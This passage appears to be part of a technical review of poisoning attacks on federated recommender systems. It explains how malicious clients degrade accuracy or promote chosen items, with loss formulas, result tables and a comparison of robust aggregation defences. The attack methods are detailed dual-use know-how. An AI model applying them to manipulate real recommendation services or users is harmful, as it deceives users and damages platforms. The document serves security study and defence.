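| Random guessing | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.099 | 0.050 | 0.099 |

Accuracy fell by 47% to 98% across these scores and the matching nDCG figures. The last row shows the score expected from ranking the 101 candidates at random, and is not a result from the paper.

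On MovieLens-100K, opposite gradients left the model no better than chance. In a separate test, a single O-D client among 943 honest ones was enough to reduce HR@10 to 0.100, and 49 such clients reduced it only slightly further, to 0.094. A single O-S client, which could update only a limited number of items, reduced HR@10 to 0.247.

The results on MovieLens-1M are harder to explain. The model scored nearly twice as well as chance, and HR@10 fell from 0.215 to 0.137 as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 5%. If the false gradients had cancelled the honest ones exactly, the model would have stayed untrained and scored at chance level, whatever the number of malicious clients. It apparently still learned something, and the paper does not explain how.

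On Steam, noise sent to every game lowered HR@5 to 0.014, meaning that about one hidden game in seventy reached the top five. A model that had learned nothing should place about one in twenty there, so this model must have been systematically ranking the hidden games too low.

A likely cause, which the paper does not test, is that noise affects obscure games more than popular ones. Counting negative samples, a game with 5 players would receive about 27 honest updates on average, and a game with 1,000 players about 1,017. With 116 malicious clients, noise makes up 81% of the updates for the obscure game and 10% for the popular one. If the attacker draws fresh noise each round, then over 200 rounds at the paper's learning rate of 0.01, the noise alone would move each number in the obscure game's embedding by about 0.11, compared with 0.014 for the popular game.

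Larger embeddings produce more extreme scores, both high and low. Most of the 100 games ranked against a hidden game are obscure and have larger embeddings, so for any user some of them will get very high scores by luck. The hidden game is more likely to be popular, with a smaller embedding and a middling score, so it seldom reaches the top five.

Results at higher malicious shares fit this explanation. As the number of malicious clients grows, noise makes up most of the updates for popular games too, and the gap between popular and obscure games narrows. Under L-D, HR@10 on Steam moved closer to random guessing as the malicious share grew, rising from 0.032 at 3% to 0.038 at 5%, 0.052 at 10% and 0.059 at 15%. L-S concentrates its noise on popular games, so one would expect it to score nearer to chance than L-D, and it did.

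Both MovieLens datasets have more updates per film from honest clients, and noise was less effective on them at lower shares of malicious clients. HR@10 fell below chance only when that share reached 5%, dropping to 0.079 on MovieLens-100K and 0.072 on MovieLens-1M.

### Starting late, and attacking other models

A real attacker would usually face a recommender that already works. To imitate this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues started the attack on the Steam dataset after 0, 20, 40 or 60 rounds of training, with 10% of clients malicious. Earlier attacks generally did more damage. Sending opposite gradients stopped the model from improving but left it with what it had already learned, whereas sending noise sharply reduced accuracy no matter when the attack began.

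The attacker who knows less is therefore the more dangerous of the two for a service with a well-trained model. Frozen embeddings would still harm such a service over time, because it could not learn about new items or changes in taste. An attacker who can see every honest gradient could also send noise, or send more than the exact opposite of those gradients and drive the embeddings backwards. O-D assumes an attacker with the most knowledge and capability, but the gradients it sends are not the most harmful ones possible.

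The same team also attacked FedGNN, a recommender built on a graph neural network, which treats users and items as points linked by interactions and combines each point's embedding with those of its neighbours. All clients share the network's weights, so the server aggregates them densely. When 10% of clients were malicious, accuracy still dropped sharply, even when those clients tampered only with item embeddings and left the network's weights alone. The weights may be better protected, but the network still needs sound embeddings to make accurate recommendations.

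Spattack still worked when the researchers trained with Adam, a method that adjusts the size of each step to the recent size of the gradients. It also worked in a separate test where honest clients added random noise to their gradients to protect privacy.

### FedAttack: training on the wrong examples

In Spattack, malicious clients send gradients that no real training run would produce. Earlier attacks were designed to look more normal. FedAttack, for example, is a form of data poisoning in which each malicious client runs the ordinary training software on badly chosen examples.

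The attacker needs accounts with believable histories, perhaps ones hacked from real users, and a list of most items in the catalogue. It does not see other clients' data or know which aggregation rule the server uses. In each round, a malicious client computes its user embedding and scores every item on its list. It labels the K highest-scoring items as negatives and the K lowest-scoring items as positives, where K is the number of items in its history. It then trains on these pairs and uploads the gradients.

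Malicious clients can train the model to score down items that it rates highly for a user but that the user has never opened. The user would often like these items, so the model learns to hide good recommendations. The malicious accounts resemble people with unusually varied tastes, and each updates only a small part of the catalogue. Wu and colleagues found that the errors build up over many rounds, while random mistakes tend to cancel out.

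The damage was modest. On MovieLens-1M, a neural recommender's HR@5 fell from 0.0135 to 0.0124 when 1% of clients were malicious and to 0.0109 when 5% were, a loss of 19%. For BERT4Rec, which uses the order of a person's past choices to predict the next one, HR@5 fell from 0.0550 to 0.0459 at 5%. These scores are much lower than Spattack's because Wu and colleagues ranked each hidden film against the full catalogue of 3,416 films. Random guessing would score about 0.0015, so both models were far better than chance even under attack.

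The paper also reports losses on a set of Amazon beauty products, but its BERT4Rec figures for that set contain an error. It lists an nDCG@5 of 0.0161 and a hit ratio (HR@5) of 0.0159 without an attack, but nDCG can't be higher than the hit ratio when each user has one hidden item.

### UA-FedRec: attacking a news recommender

News articles go out of date within days, too soon for a news recommender to learn an embedding for each one from readers' clicks. The recommender instead uses one network to compute an article's embedding from its headline and another to summarise what a reader has clicked on. Every client trains both networks, so an attacker can't rely on some items having few honest updates.

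Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *UA-FedRec*, attacked such a system in three ways at once:

- For each article, the malicious clients find the most similar and the least similar article. They then train the headline network to push the similar pair apart and pull the dissimilar pair together.
- They estimate the average honest update to the reader network from the real data on their own devices. They shift every number in that estimate against its sign, by up to four times its standard deviation.
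- They exaggerate how much data they have. Many servers give more weight to clients with more training examples. In MIND, a public dataset from Microsoft's news site, the malicious clients' real counts averaged 3.14, and the formula in the paper would have each of them claim 12.

To avoid standing out, the attackers also limit the length of their updates to the headline network, using the lengths of their own honest updates as a guide.

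Yi and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that the model scores a clicked article above one that the reader ignored. Random guessing gives 50%. When 1% of clients were malicious, AUC on the MIND dataset fell from 66.7% to 55.8% for one model and to 54.3% for another, so the models lost roughly two thirds to three quarters of their advantage over chance. On a second dataset, from Microsoft's news app, they lost about 40% of it. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker knew only a tenth of the articles. Leaving out the changes to the reader network made little difference, probably because the article embeddings it received were already distorted.

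FedAttack had no measurable effect in the same tests. On MIND, AUC was 66.7% for the first model and 66.9% for the second, about the same as without an attack. Yi and colleagues conclude that the attack works only on recommenders that learn a separate embedding for each item.

These results show that federated recommenders have weaknesses besides sparse aggregation. An attacker who controls 1% of the clients can seriously damage parameters that every client updates, at least when the server has no defence and trusts clients to report how much data they hold.

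### ClusterAttack: making items indistinguishable

In *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) attack recommenders that have one embedding per item. Their method, ClusterAttack, moves the item embeddings into a few tight groups. A user's score for an item is the dot product of their embeddings, so two items with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same score from every user. The model can then no longer rank those items by a particular user's preferences.

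A malicious client first sorts the current item embeddings into K groups with k-means, a standard method that puts each point in the group with the nearest centre. It then computes the loss

Σ ‖v_j − c(j)‖²

where v_j is the embedding of item j and c(j) is the centre of its group. The gradient for each item is 2(v_j − c(j)), so a training step moves the item straight towards its centre. To keep each gradient to a plausible length, the client works out its own honest gradients as well and sets a limit of between zero and three standard deviations above their average length.

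Reducing the number of groups, K, would do more harm, but a small number of malicious clients may be unable to move so many items so far. The attacker therefore reduces K to strengthen the attack if the loss has mostly been falling, and increases K to make the task easier if the loss has mostly been rising. With an upper limit of 50 groups, one increase takes K from 2 to 8.

Yu and colleagues let the attacker control 1% of the clients and had the server select 50 clients per round, so about 60% of rounds would include no malicious client. Their attack still cut HR@5 for matrix factorisation on MovieLens-1M by 31%, from 0.0355 to 0.0245. For SASRec, a model that uses the order of past choices, HR@5 fell by 39%. On Gowalla, a larger dataset of visits to places, it fell by 34% for matrix factorisation and 32% for SASRec. FedAttack reduced HR@5 by only 5% to 7% in the same four tests.

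As with FedAttack, the damaged models still performed much better than chance, which is about 0.0013 for a catalogue of 3,706 films. ClusterAttack is also easier to detect than its length limit suggests. Each malicious client sends a gradient for every item in the catalogue, so a server could detect the attack by counting the items in each upload.

### Testing the older attacks again

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared Spattack with six older attacks under the same conditions, again with a 3% malicious share and no defence. Two of the six were FedAttack and ClusterAttack. The other four came from ordinary federated learning:

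- Label flipping swaps positive and negative examples.
- The Gaussian attack sends random gradients that imitate the spread of honest ones.
- LIE is the small-change method from *A Little Is Enough*.
- The Fang attack takes the average honest gradient and adds noise in the opposite direction.

| HR@5 | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.573 |
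| Label flipping | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.479 |
| FedAttack | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.480 |
| Gaussian | 0.255 | 0.305 | 0.488 |
| LIE | 0.254 | 0.305 | 0.486 |
| ClusterAttack | 0.246 | 0.303 | 0.426 |
| Fang | 0.196 | 0.283 | 0.028 |

Most of the older attacks barely changed accuracy on the MovieLens datasets. On Steam, four quite different methods all lowered HR@5 to between 0.479 and 0.488. This suggests that the loss came more from adding 116 misbehaving accounts than from the details of each attack.

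Some of the percentages the paper prints beside these scores do not match them. On MovieLens-100K, for example, it lists label flipping as a 3% loss, although the score of 0.2517 is slightly above the unattacked 0.2513. The percentages for all six older attacks on that dataset would fit an unattacked HR@5 of about 0.26, so they may come from a different training run. Spattack's percentages match the printed scores. The errors make some harmless attacks look slightly harmful, but they are small and do not affect the comparison much.

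ClusterAttack was far less effective here than in its own paper. On MovieLens-1M, it cut HR@5 by 3% when 3% of clients were malicious, whereas Yu and colleagues had measured a 31% cut with 1%. The two tests used the same films and type of model but differed in several other ways.

One difference is how the tests rank films. In Yu and colleagues' test, a hidden film scores a hit if it ranks in the top five of nearly all 3,706 films. The 2025 test ranks it against 100 random films, so it only needs to be in roughly the top 5% overall. An attack that scrambles the order of similar films could easily spoil the first result without affecting the second. Yu and colleagues also trained with Adam, while the 2025 test used plain gradient descent. Adam enlarges the steps for parameters with small gradients, so it may have given ClusterAttack's short gradients more influence. The later test also allowed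 at most 10 groups instead of 50. Neither paper changes these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

The Fang attack was the only older method to rival Spattack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues say it is weaker because it ignores sparse aggregation. Zeros from clients with no update for an item shrink both the average honest gradient and the false gradients based on it. That could explain the results on MovieLens, but the attack should weaken most on Steam, where the data are sparsest. There the Fang attack reduced HR@5 to 0.028, and only one of the four Spattack variants, which sent noise to every game, reduced it further.

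## How do malicious clients get a chosen item recommended?

In matrix factorisation, an attacker can promote one game by changing only its embedding, which changes the game's score on every device at once. The other games keep their embeddings, so users still get sensible recommendations alongside the promoted game.

The attacker usually picks a cold item, one with few or no interactions, because a popular item needs little help. Honest clients do little to keep a cold item's score low. Suppose for simplicity that all users have the same embedding u and the model gives the item a score x̂ between 0 and 1. With cross-entropy loss, an honest client that draws the item as a negative sample sends the gradient x̂u. A malicious client that labels it as a positive sends (x̂ − 1)u. When x̂ is 0.02, one malicious gradient is as large as 49 honest ones combined.

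Honest clients' updates lower the item's score x̂ more strongly as it rises, and they balance the malicious updates when x̂ equals the malicious fraction of the item's updates. With 5% of clients malicious, this balance occurs at about 0.90 for a Steam game nobody has played and 0.44 for an unwatched film in MovieLens-100K. A malicious client that writes its own gradients can raise the score further by making them larger, so it doesn't need a majority of the item's updates if the server uses a plain sum or average.

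Real users have different tastes, so an attack's success also depends on which users the fake accounts resemble. Rong, Ye and colleagues tested three simple attacks in which fake accounts ran the normal training software on invented histories of 30 items, including the target. On Steam, with 5% of clients malicious, filling the histories with random games put the target in the top five recommendations for 0.2% of users. Choosing a tenth of those games from the most popular ones raised this to 7%, and choosing all of them that way raised it to 72%. On MovieLens-100K, where a cold film gets more honest updates, none of the three attacks put the target in the top five for more than about 0.1% of users.

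### Making the target resemble popular items

Pairing the chosen item with popular ones helps because recommenders tend to over-recommend popular items. In *PipAttack*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) used this bias to attack federated recommenders. They noticed that the embeddings of popular items move closer together during training, so a small classifier can estimate an item's popularity from its embedding alone.

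The attacker sorts the catalogue into three levels of popularity, using public clues such as music charts or sales counts, and trains the classifier on the current embeddings. It then adjusts the target's embedding to minimise

L_exp + α·L_pop + γ·L_dis

where α and γ are weights. L_exp falls as the malicious accounts' own scores for the target rise. L_pop falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the target belongs in the top level. L_dis keeps the false gradients close to those the accounts would have sent honestly.

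Zhang, Huang and colleagues attacked a neural recommender that had already trained normally, and targeted the least popular item. With 10% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, or 5% on a set of Amazon phone products, the item reached every user's top five after about 40 epochs (passes through the training data). In a separate test with 20% of clients malicious, removing L_pop, which disguises the item as popular, slowed the attack, but the item still reached every user. The researchers took their popularity levels from the full dataset, while a real attacker would have to estimate them.

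Later attacks infer popularity from the model itself. In PoisonFRS, an attack from Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, the attacker averages all the item embeddings. Most items are unpopular, so the average should look like an unpopular item. The attacker picks the k items whose embeddings have the smallest dot product with this average, and sets a goal for the target:

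v* = (λ/k) · (sum of the k embeddings)

The target's score for any user is λ times the average score of the k items, where λ is above 1. Each fake account then sends the difference between v* and the target's current embedding.

Sparse aggregation makes this fast. If the server averages the updates for each item, and fake accounts send a fraction φ of the target's updates, the target moves about φ of the remaining distance to v* in each round. When φ is 0.9, one round covers 90% of the distance. When φ is 0.1, it takes 22 rounds to cover the same distance, and more when honest updates pull the other way.

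The fake accounts also send updates for some other items to keep their embeddings where they were when the attack began. This makes the accounts look more normal and slows the climb of honest users' favourites back above the target. Yin, Xu and colleagues report that PoisonFRS got its target recommended to more than 70% of real users on a dataset from the review site Yelp, with fake accounts making up only 0.05% of users.

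PIECK, from Zhang, Li and colleagues, finds popular items by measuring how far each item's embedding moves between rounds. Popular items receive gradients from more clients, so their embeddings tend to move further and take longer to settle. A malicious client sums each item's movement over two intervals between the rounds in which the server selects it, then picks the N items with the largest totals. On MovieLens-100K, a few unpopular films were among the 50 with the fastest-moving embeddings after four or eight rounds, but most of these had dropped out by round 20.

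PIECK has two versions. PIECK-IPE (for "item popularity enhancement") turns the target's embedding towards those of the popular items. For a single target t, its loss is

L_IPE = −λ · Σ_P (1/|P|) · Σ_{k in P} κ_k · cos(v_k, v_t)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. κ_k gives more weight to more popular items, and λ is a constant unrelated to the λ in PoisonFRS. The outer sum runs over two groups P, the popular items whose embeddings already point in roughly the same direction as the target's and those whose embeddings do not. Averaging each group separately prevents the larger one from outweighing the smaller. Minimising the loss makes the target resemble several kinds of popular item at once.

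Both refinements made the attack more effective. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K and 5% of clients malicious, plain cosine similarity gave an ER@10 of 46%. Adding the popularity weights raised it to 71%, and splitting the items into two groups raised it to 87%. However, the effect faded as training went on and recommendations became more personal, because even the most popular items no longer suited everyone.

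### Imitating users and fitting the target to them

An attacker who knew every user's embedding could raise the target's scores directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive the gradient for this ideal attack. In matrix factorisation, it equals minus the average of the honest users' embeddings, so the attacker needs only a good estimate of that average. This also helps explain why copying popular items works. A popular item scores well with many users, so its embedding tends to point towards the average user embedding.

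**FedRecAttack**, from Rong, Ye and colleagues, estimates users from the small part of their activity that is public, such as likes and comments. The researchers' default is 1% of interactions, or about one film per user on MovieLens-100K. In each round, the attacker holds the item embeddings fixed and finds the user embeddings that best fit the public interactions. For each estimated user i and target t, it then computes the loss

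g(s_i − x_it), where g(z) = z if z ≥ 0 and e^z − 1 if z < 0

Here x_it is the user's score for the target, and s_i is the lowest score among the other items on the user's recommendation list. Minimising the sum of these losses raises the target's score for users whose lists it has not reached. Once the target is on a user's list, the slope of g shrinks. When the target's score exceeds s_i by 2, for example, the slope is 14% of its value before the target made the list. The attack therefore raises the target's score just enough for it to appear, which limits the disturbance to other recommendations.

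The attacker divides the resulting gradients among its accounts. Each account sends gradients for at most 60 items, always including the target, and the gradient for any one item has a length of at most 1.

On MovieLens-100K, ER@5 was 0.1% with 1% of clients malicious and 0.4% with 2%, but jumped to 69% with 3% and reached 94% with 5%. With 3% of clients malicious, it was 97% on MovieLens-1M and 98% on Steam.

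Rong, Ye and colleagues do not explain the jump, but a likely reason is the limit on gradient length, which caps each malicious account's influence. About 19 accounts are malicious at 2% and 28 at 3%, which may have been too few to overcome the roughly 63 honest clients that would draw an unwatched film as a negative. At 3% on Steam, about 113 malicious accounts compete with only 22 honest clients of this kind.

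The public interactions were essential. Without them, ER@5 was zero on all three datasets, even with 5% of clients malicious.

**A-ra and A-hum**, from *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios* (Rong, He and Chen, 2022), need no such data and were designed for neural recommenders. A-ra draws imaginary user embeddings from a normal distribution centred on zero and computes gradients that raise the target item's score for all of them. The malicious clients send gradients for both the scoring network and the target item's embedding.

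A-hum also accounts for honest clients that hold the target as a negative example and keep lowering its score. It starts from the same random embeddings, but first adjusts each one to make the model's score for the target as low as possible. This produces simulated users with little interest in the target, and the attack then raises the target's score for them. Rong, He and Chen recommend the extra step when very few clients are malicious.

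In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues with 5% of clients malicious, the A-ra and A-hum attacks each got the target item recommended to every user of a neural recommender on all three datasets. Against matrix factorisation, A-ra reached at most 0.1% of users and A-hum between 13% and 31%. They point out that matrix factorisation has no scoring network to poison. A-ra also estimates the average user poorly, because its random embeddings are centred on zero and cancel out, so their average gives the target item almost no direction to move in.

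A scoring network removes this obstacle because it takes the user and item embeddings side by side and can learn to add a term to the score that depends only on the item. By increasing that term, the attacker raises the target item's score for every user, whatever their tastes. With a dot product, the attacker can do this only if users' embeddings have a direction in common.

**PSMU**, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, invents histories for fake users. According to *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), it chooses random items for each fake user, learns an embedding that fits them, and promotes the target item to that user. Yin, Xu and colleagues note that the invented histories need to resemble real ones, which is difficult when data are sparse, and that training new fake users in every round slows the attack.

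**PIECK-UEA** (for "user embedding approximation") uses popular items in place of users. It finds the popular items in the same way as PIECK-IPE and then minimises

L_UEA = −(1/N) · Σ_k ln Ψ(v_k, v_t)

where the sum runs over the N popular items and Ψ is the model's formula for scoring an item for a user. In other words, it treats each popular item's embedding as a user's and raises the score that this "user" would give the target. The substitution makes sense because training pulls users and the items they choose towards each other. On MovieLens-100K, 98% of users had watched at least one of the top ten films that PIECK found.

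With matrix factorisation and 5% of clients malicious, PIECK-UEA got the chosen item recommended to 93% of users on MovieLens-100K, 98% on MovieLens-1M and 72% on Amazon Digital Music. For PIECK-IPE, the figures on the same datasets were 87%, 90% and 50%. Ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal either attack, because neither changed HR@10 by more than about one percentage point, and on MovieLens-100K accuracy was slightly higher under attack.

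### Promoting an item to one group

The attacks described so far are meant to get an item recommended to all users. Subgroup Spattack, from Yan and colleagues, targets only a chosen group, which might be older people if the attacker sells health supplements. Fewer people then see the misplaced recommendation, so fewer might report it.

The attacker starts with a few items that suggest membership of the group, such as medicines and walking sticks. In each round, every malicious client takes four steps:

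1. It adds the items whose embeddings are closest to the average of the starting items.
2. It creates two sets of imaginary users. Members of the target group like the items on this list and dislike the target, which makes them hard to persuade. Non-members like randomly chosen items.
3. While fitting these embeddings, it pushes the two sets apart. For a member u and a non-member w, it adds the penalty ½·max(0, δ − ‖u − w‖)², which is zero once they are at least δ apart.
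4. It computes gradients that raise the target's score for members, lower it for non-members, and turn the target's embedding towards the items on the list. The balance between raising and lowering depends on where the target ranks in each set, and the adjustment grows during training.

Yan and colleagues compared this attack with seven earlier ones on a neural recommender. They made 0.1% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M (about six accounts) and 0.2% on the two smaller datasets, MovieLens-100K (about two) and Steam (seven or eight). The table gives ER@5 for users inside and outside the target group.

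| Attack | MovieLens-100K: inside | Outside | MovieLens-1M: inside | Outside | Steam: inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | 100% | 14.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| FedRecAttack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A-hum | 100% | 13.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.6% |
| PSMU | 100% | 34.8% | 100% | 32.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| PoisonFRS | 0% | 0% | 10.1% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| PIECK-UEA | 100% | 16.0% | 100% | 58.4% | 27.9% | 0.3% |
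| PIECK-IPE | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subgroup Spattack | 100% | 6.3% | 100% | 3.8% | 100% | 6.3% |

Subgroup Spattack got the chosen item recommended to every user in the target group on every dataset, and to only 4% to 6% of other users. Accuracy, measured by HR@10, hardly changed. It fell from 8.5% to 8.2% on MovieLens-100K and by about 0.1 points on Steam, and did not fall on MovieLens-1M. A-hum lowered HR@10 on Steam much more, from 8.0% to 6.4%.

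The separation was much weaker in the top ten. ER@10 outside the target group was 12% on MovieLens-1M, 38% on MovieLens-100K and 58% on Steam, so most Steam users outside the group still saw the target item. PIECK-UEA, which was not designed to avoid any users, reached 77% of the group and only 4% of other users on Steam. It therefore scored better than subgroup Spattack on Yan and colleagues' combined measure of reaching the group and avoiding other users.

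The target groups were also very small. Each included only users who had interacted with every starting item, ten for the MovieLens datasets and five for Steam. Only seven users qualified on MovieLens-100K, so "100%" there means all seven. The Steam percentages are consistent with a group of 61. The users in each group had all chosen the same fairly popular items, which should make them easier to imitate than a group defined by age or health.

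### Recommenders that follow the order of choices

SASRec and BERT4Rec learn from the order of users' past choices. A shared network computes each user's current interests from their history, so there is no stored user embedding for an attacker to estimate. *DARTS* (Qin, Luo and Chu, 2025) attacks such models using only the histories held by the malicious clients.

DARTS first finds the item in a history that most affects the target's score. It tries up to nine similar items in that place and keeps the one that raises the score most, then trains the model to predict the target as the next choice. It also adds a contrastive loss, which pulls an embedding towards a chosen example and away from others:

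−ln [e^(s₊) / (e^(s₊) + Σ e^(s₋))]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the target's embedding and the average embedding of the items in the user's history, and each s₋ is the target's similarity to one of 100 random items that the user has not chosen. The loss falls as the target's embedding moves towards that average and away from the random items.

DARTS needed very few accounts to attack SASRec. With 0.1% of clients malicious, or about six accounts on MovieLens-1M and four on Steam, ER@10 was above 99% on both datasets. HR@10 fell from 0.106 to 0.093 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.314 to 0.294 on Steam, a larger loss than PIECK caused. BERT4Rec was much harder to attack, with ER@10 staying below 0.5% at the same share and reaching 99% only when 1% of clients were malicious. Qin and colleagues attribute this to BERT4Rec's use of context from both before and after an item in a sequence,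 which may help it correct for a distorted history.

In DARTS, malicious clients replace an item and train on the target, and they also use a contrastive loss. The attack needed both parts. With 0.05% of clients malicious on MovieLens-1M, the first part alone gave an ER@10 of 74%, while the contrastive loss alone gave 0.2%. On Steam, with the same share of malicious clients, the first part alone put the target in the top 30 for only 10% of users, and adding the contrastive loss raised this to 83%.

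Two tables give different ER@10 values, 90% and 99%, for the full attack on MovieLens-1M at that share. Qin and colleagues ranked each target against 1,000 random items instead of the whole catalogue. A place in the top ten of that sample corresponds to roughly the top 37 of all 3,706 films, so fewer users would see the target in a real list of ten.

### Why papers rank the attacks differently

FedRecAttack got its chosen item recommended to nearly all users in its own paper, but to none in the comparison by Yan and colleagues. PIECK-IPE's reach fell from 90% of users on MovieLens-1M to none. The results differ partly because the attacks rely on different information and suit different models. The next table shows what each attack needs beyond what any participant receives, and its ER@10 on MovieLens-1M in tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, in which 5% of clients were malicious.

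| Attack | Extra information needed | Matrix factorisation | Neural recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipAttack | Each item's rough popularity | 16.8% | 100% |
| FedRecAttack | Some users' interactions | 0% | 0% |
| A-ra | None | 0% | 100% |
| A-hum | None | 12.9% | 100% |
| PIECK-IPE | None | 90.5% | 100% |
| PIECK-UEA | None | 98.0% | 100% |
| PSMU | None, but believable invented histories | Not tested | Not tested |
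| PoisonFRS | None | Not tested | Not tested |

Zhang, Li and colleagues ran PipAttack and FedRecAttack without the extra information, arguing that a real attacker would seldom have it. That fairly tests what an attacker can do without the information, but it doesn't show that the methods are weak when it is available. The FedRecAttack paper had already reported that the attack fails completely without public interactions. On a site that displays likes or play counts, an attacker could use either method as intended.

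The choice of model matters just as much. On the neural recommender, five of the six attacks tested got the chosen item recommended to every user, so those results can't show which of the five is strongest. With matrix factorisation, their scores ranged from 0% to 98%.

The number of malicious accounts explains some of the zeros in the comparison by Yan and colleagues. FedRecAttack barely worked on MovieLens-100K with 2% of clients malicious, so it was unlikely to succeed with 0.2%. PIECK-IPE and PoisonFRS may also have done worse because training was short, at 30 rounds, and each embedding had only eight numbers. Both attacks use the embeddings to estimate which items are popular, and the embeddings might not have reflected popularity well by then. No one has tested this explanation.

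Rong, Ye and colleagues found attacks easier on sparser datasets, as one would expect if honest updates protect an item. In the later comparison, however, six of the seven older attacks reached 0.3% or less of the users outside the target group on Steam, while several did far better on the denser MovieLens datasets. Having few honest updates makes a cold item easier to move, but the attacker still has to know where to move it, and sparse data may make popular items and typical users harder to imitate.

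Claims about stealth also depend on the set-up. Rong, Ye and colleagues report that on MovieLens-1M, with 10% of clients malicious, FedRecAttack lowered HR@10 only from 0.594 to 0.590, while PipAttack lowered it to 0.438. But they ran PipAttack and three other attacks under the settings of the PipAttack paper. HR@10 was between 0.43 and 0.45 under all four, whether 10% or 40% of clients were malicious, and even when an attack failed to promote the target at all. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from those settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that PipAttack with 5% of clients malicious lowered HR@10 by only 0.3 percentage points for matrix factorisation and 1.2 for a neural model.

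None of these results required the attacker to outnumber honest clients. With six malicious accounts on MovieLens-1M, PipAttack and A-hum put their target in every user's top five. Even a film that nobody had watched could expect about 282 honest updates, so malicious updates would make up only about 2% of its total. When the server adds or averages the updates it receives, a few large gradients can be enough, and attacks on a neural recommender can also work through the shared network. A majority on the target item becomes important when the server limits or discards unusual updates.

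## Do standard robust aggregation rules stop these attacks?

Two tests on MovieLens-100K had opposite results. In both, the model used matrix factorisation, 5% of clients were malicious, and each film's updates were combined by taking their median. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the median completely stopped three attacks that promoted a chosen film. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that an untargeted attack pushed accuracy below random guessing despite the median.

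Counting the honest and malicious updates for each item explains many of the results below, but not all, because some attacks succeed without a malicious majority. Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

### What the rules cost when nobody attacks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report damage as a percentage drop from the same rule's score without an attack. They print few of these baseline scores, but dividing the score under attack by the percentage that remained gives the missing ones to about two digits. The table gives HR@5.

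| Rule | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.251 | 0.312 | 0.573 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Norm clipping | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Krum | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

On Steam, the median roughly halves HR@5 even without an attack. HR@10 falls less, from 0.69 to about 0.51. Krum reduces accuracy on every dataset, as expected, because it keeps only one client's update. The trimmed mean matches the plain mean on every dataset, probably because the researchers trimmed nothing when there were no malicious clients. A real server would have to trim even when there was no attack, because it would not know whether it was under attack.

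Percentage losses can therefore be misleading. In one attack on Steam by 1% of clients, HR@5 fell by 38% with the median and 65% with the trimmed mean, but it was still higher with the trimmed mean (0.200) than with the median (0.172).

Rules that discard updates harm unpopular items most. Suppose a puzzle game has five players, and 22 other clients have drawn it as a negative sample. The players share a strong taste that shows up in one number of their embeddings, so each sends −1.0 for that number. The other 22 don't share that taste, and half send 0.05 and half send −0.05. The mean is −0.19, which moves the game towards its players. The median is only −0.05. A trimmed mean that drops five values from each end removes all the players' updates and gives about −0.01. Updates from five people with an unusual taste look much like updates from five attackers. The problem is smaller for a popular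 film, because its viewers send most of its updates.

Tests of targeted attacks also give an idea of how much the defences reduce accuracy, since those attacks barely change it themselves. In the MovieLens-100K tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, HR@10 for matrix factorisation was about 57% with no defence, 55% with the median or norm clipping, and 51% with Krum. Yan and colleagues found a larger relative drop with the median in a neural recommender, where HR@10 fell from 8.2% to 6.9% on MovieLens-100K and from 7.9% to 6.2% on Steam.

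### Opposite gradients cause a sudden collapse

In the strongest version of Spattack, malicious clients send the opposite of the honest gradients for every item. The table shows HR@5 under this attack. Random guessing would score 0.050.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accounts | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Norm clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1% | 9 | 0.055 | 0.231 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.197 |
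| | 3% | 29 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.065 | 0.026 | 0.141 |
| | 5% | 49 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1% | 61 | 0.115 | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.236 | 0.300 |
| | 3% | 186 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.037 | 0.290 |
| | 5% | 317 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.144 |
| Steam | 1% | 37 | 0.068 | 0.172 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.072 |
| | 3% | 116 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.069 |
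| | 5% | 197 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.068 |

On MovieLens-1M, a recommender using median aggregation lost about 5% of its accuracy when 1% of clients were malicious and 87% when 3% were. Norm clipping tolerated a larger share of malicious clients, with accuracy falling 5% when 3% were malicious and 53% when 5% were. On Steam, norm clipping failed with only 1% of clients malicious.

A separate test on MovieLens-100K increased the number of malicious accounts in smaller steps. With the median, HR@10 was 0.385 without an attack, 0.382 with one malicious account, 0.374 with five and 0.351 with nine, but it fell to 0.273 with 29 and 0.073 with 49. The median does improve on the plain mean against very small attacks, since a single malicious account reduced HR@10 to 0.100 when the mean was used.

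At a 5% share, however, the median and the trimmed mean scored worse than the plain mean on all three datasets, and worse than chance. Suppose five honest clients each send −0.3 for a film, and six malicious clients each send +0.25. The updates add up to zero, so the mean leaves the film's embedding unchanged. The median is +0.25, so it moves the embedding in the opposite direction from the honest updates. When most of the updates are malicious, the honest ones still affect the mean but may have no effect on the median.

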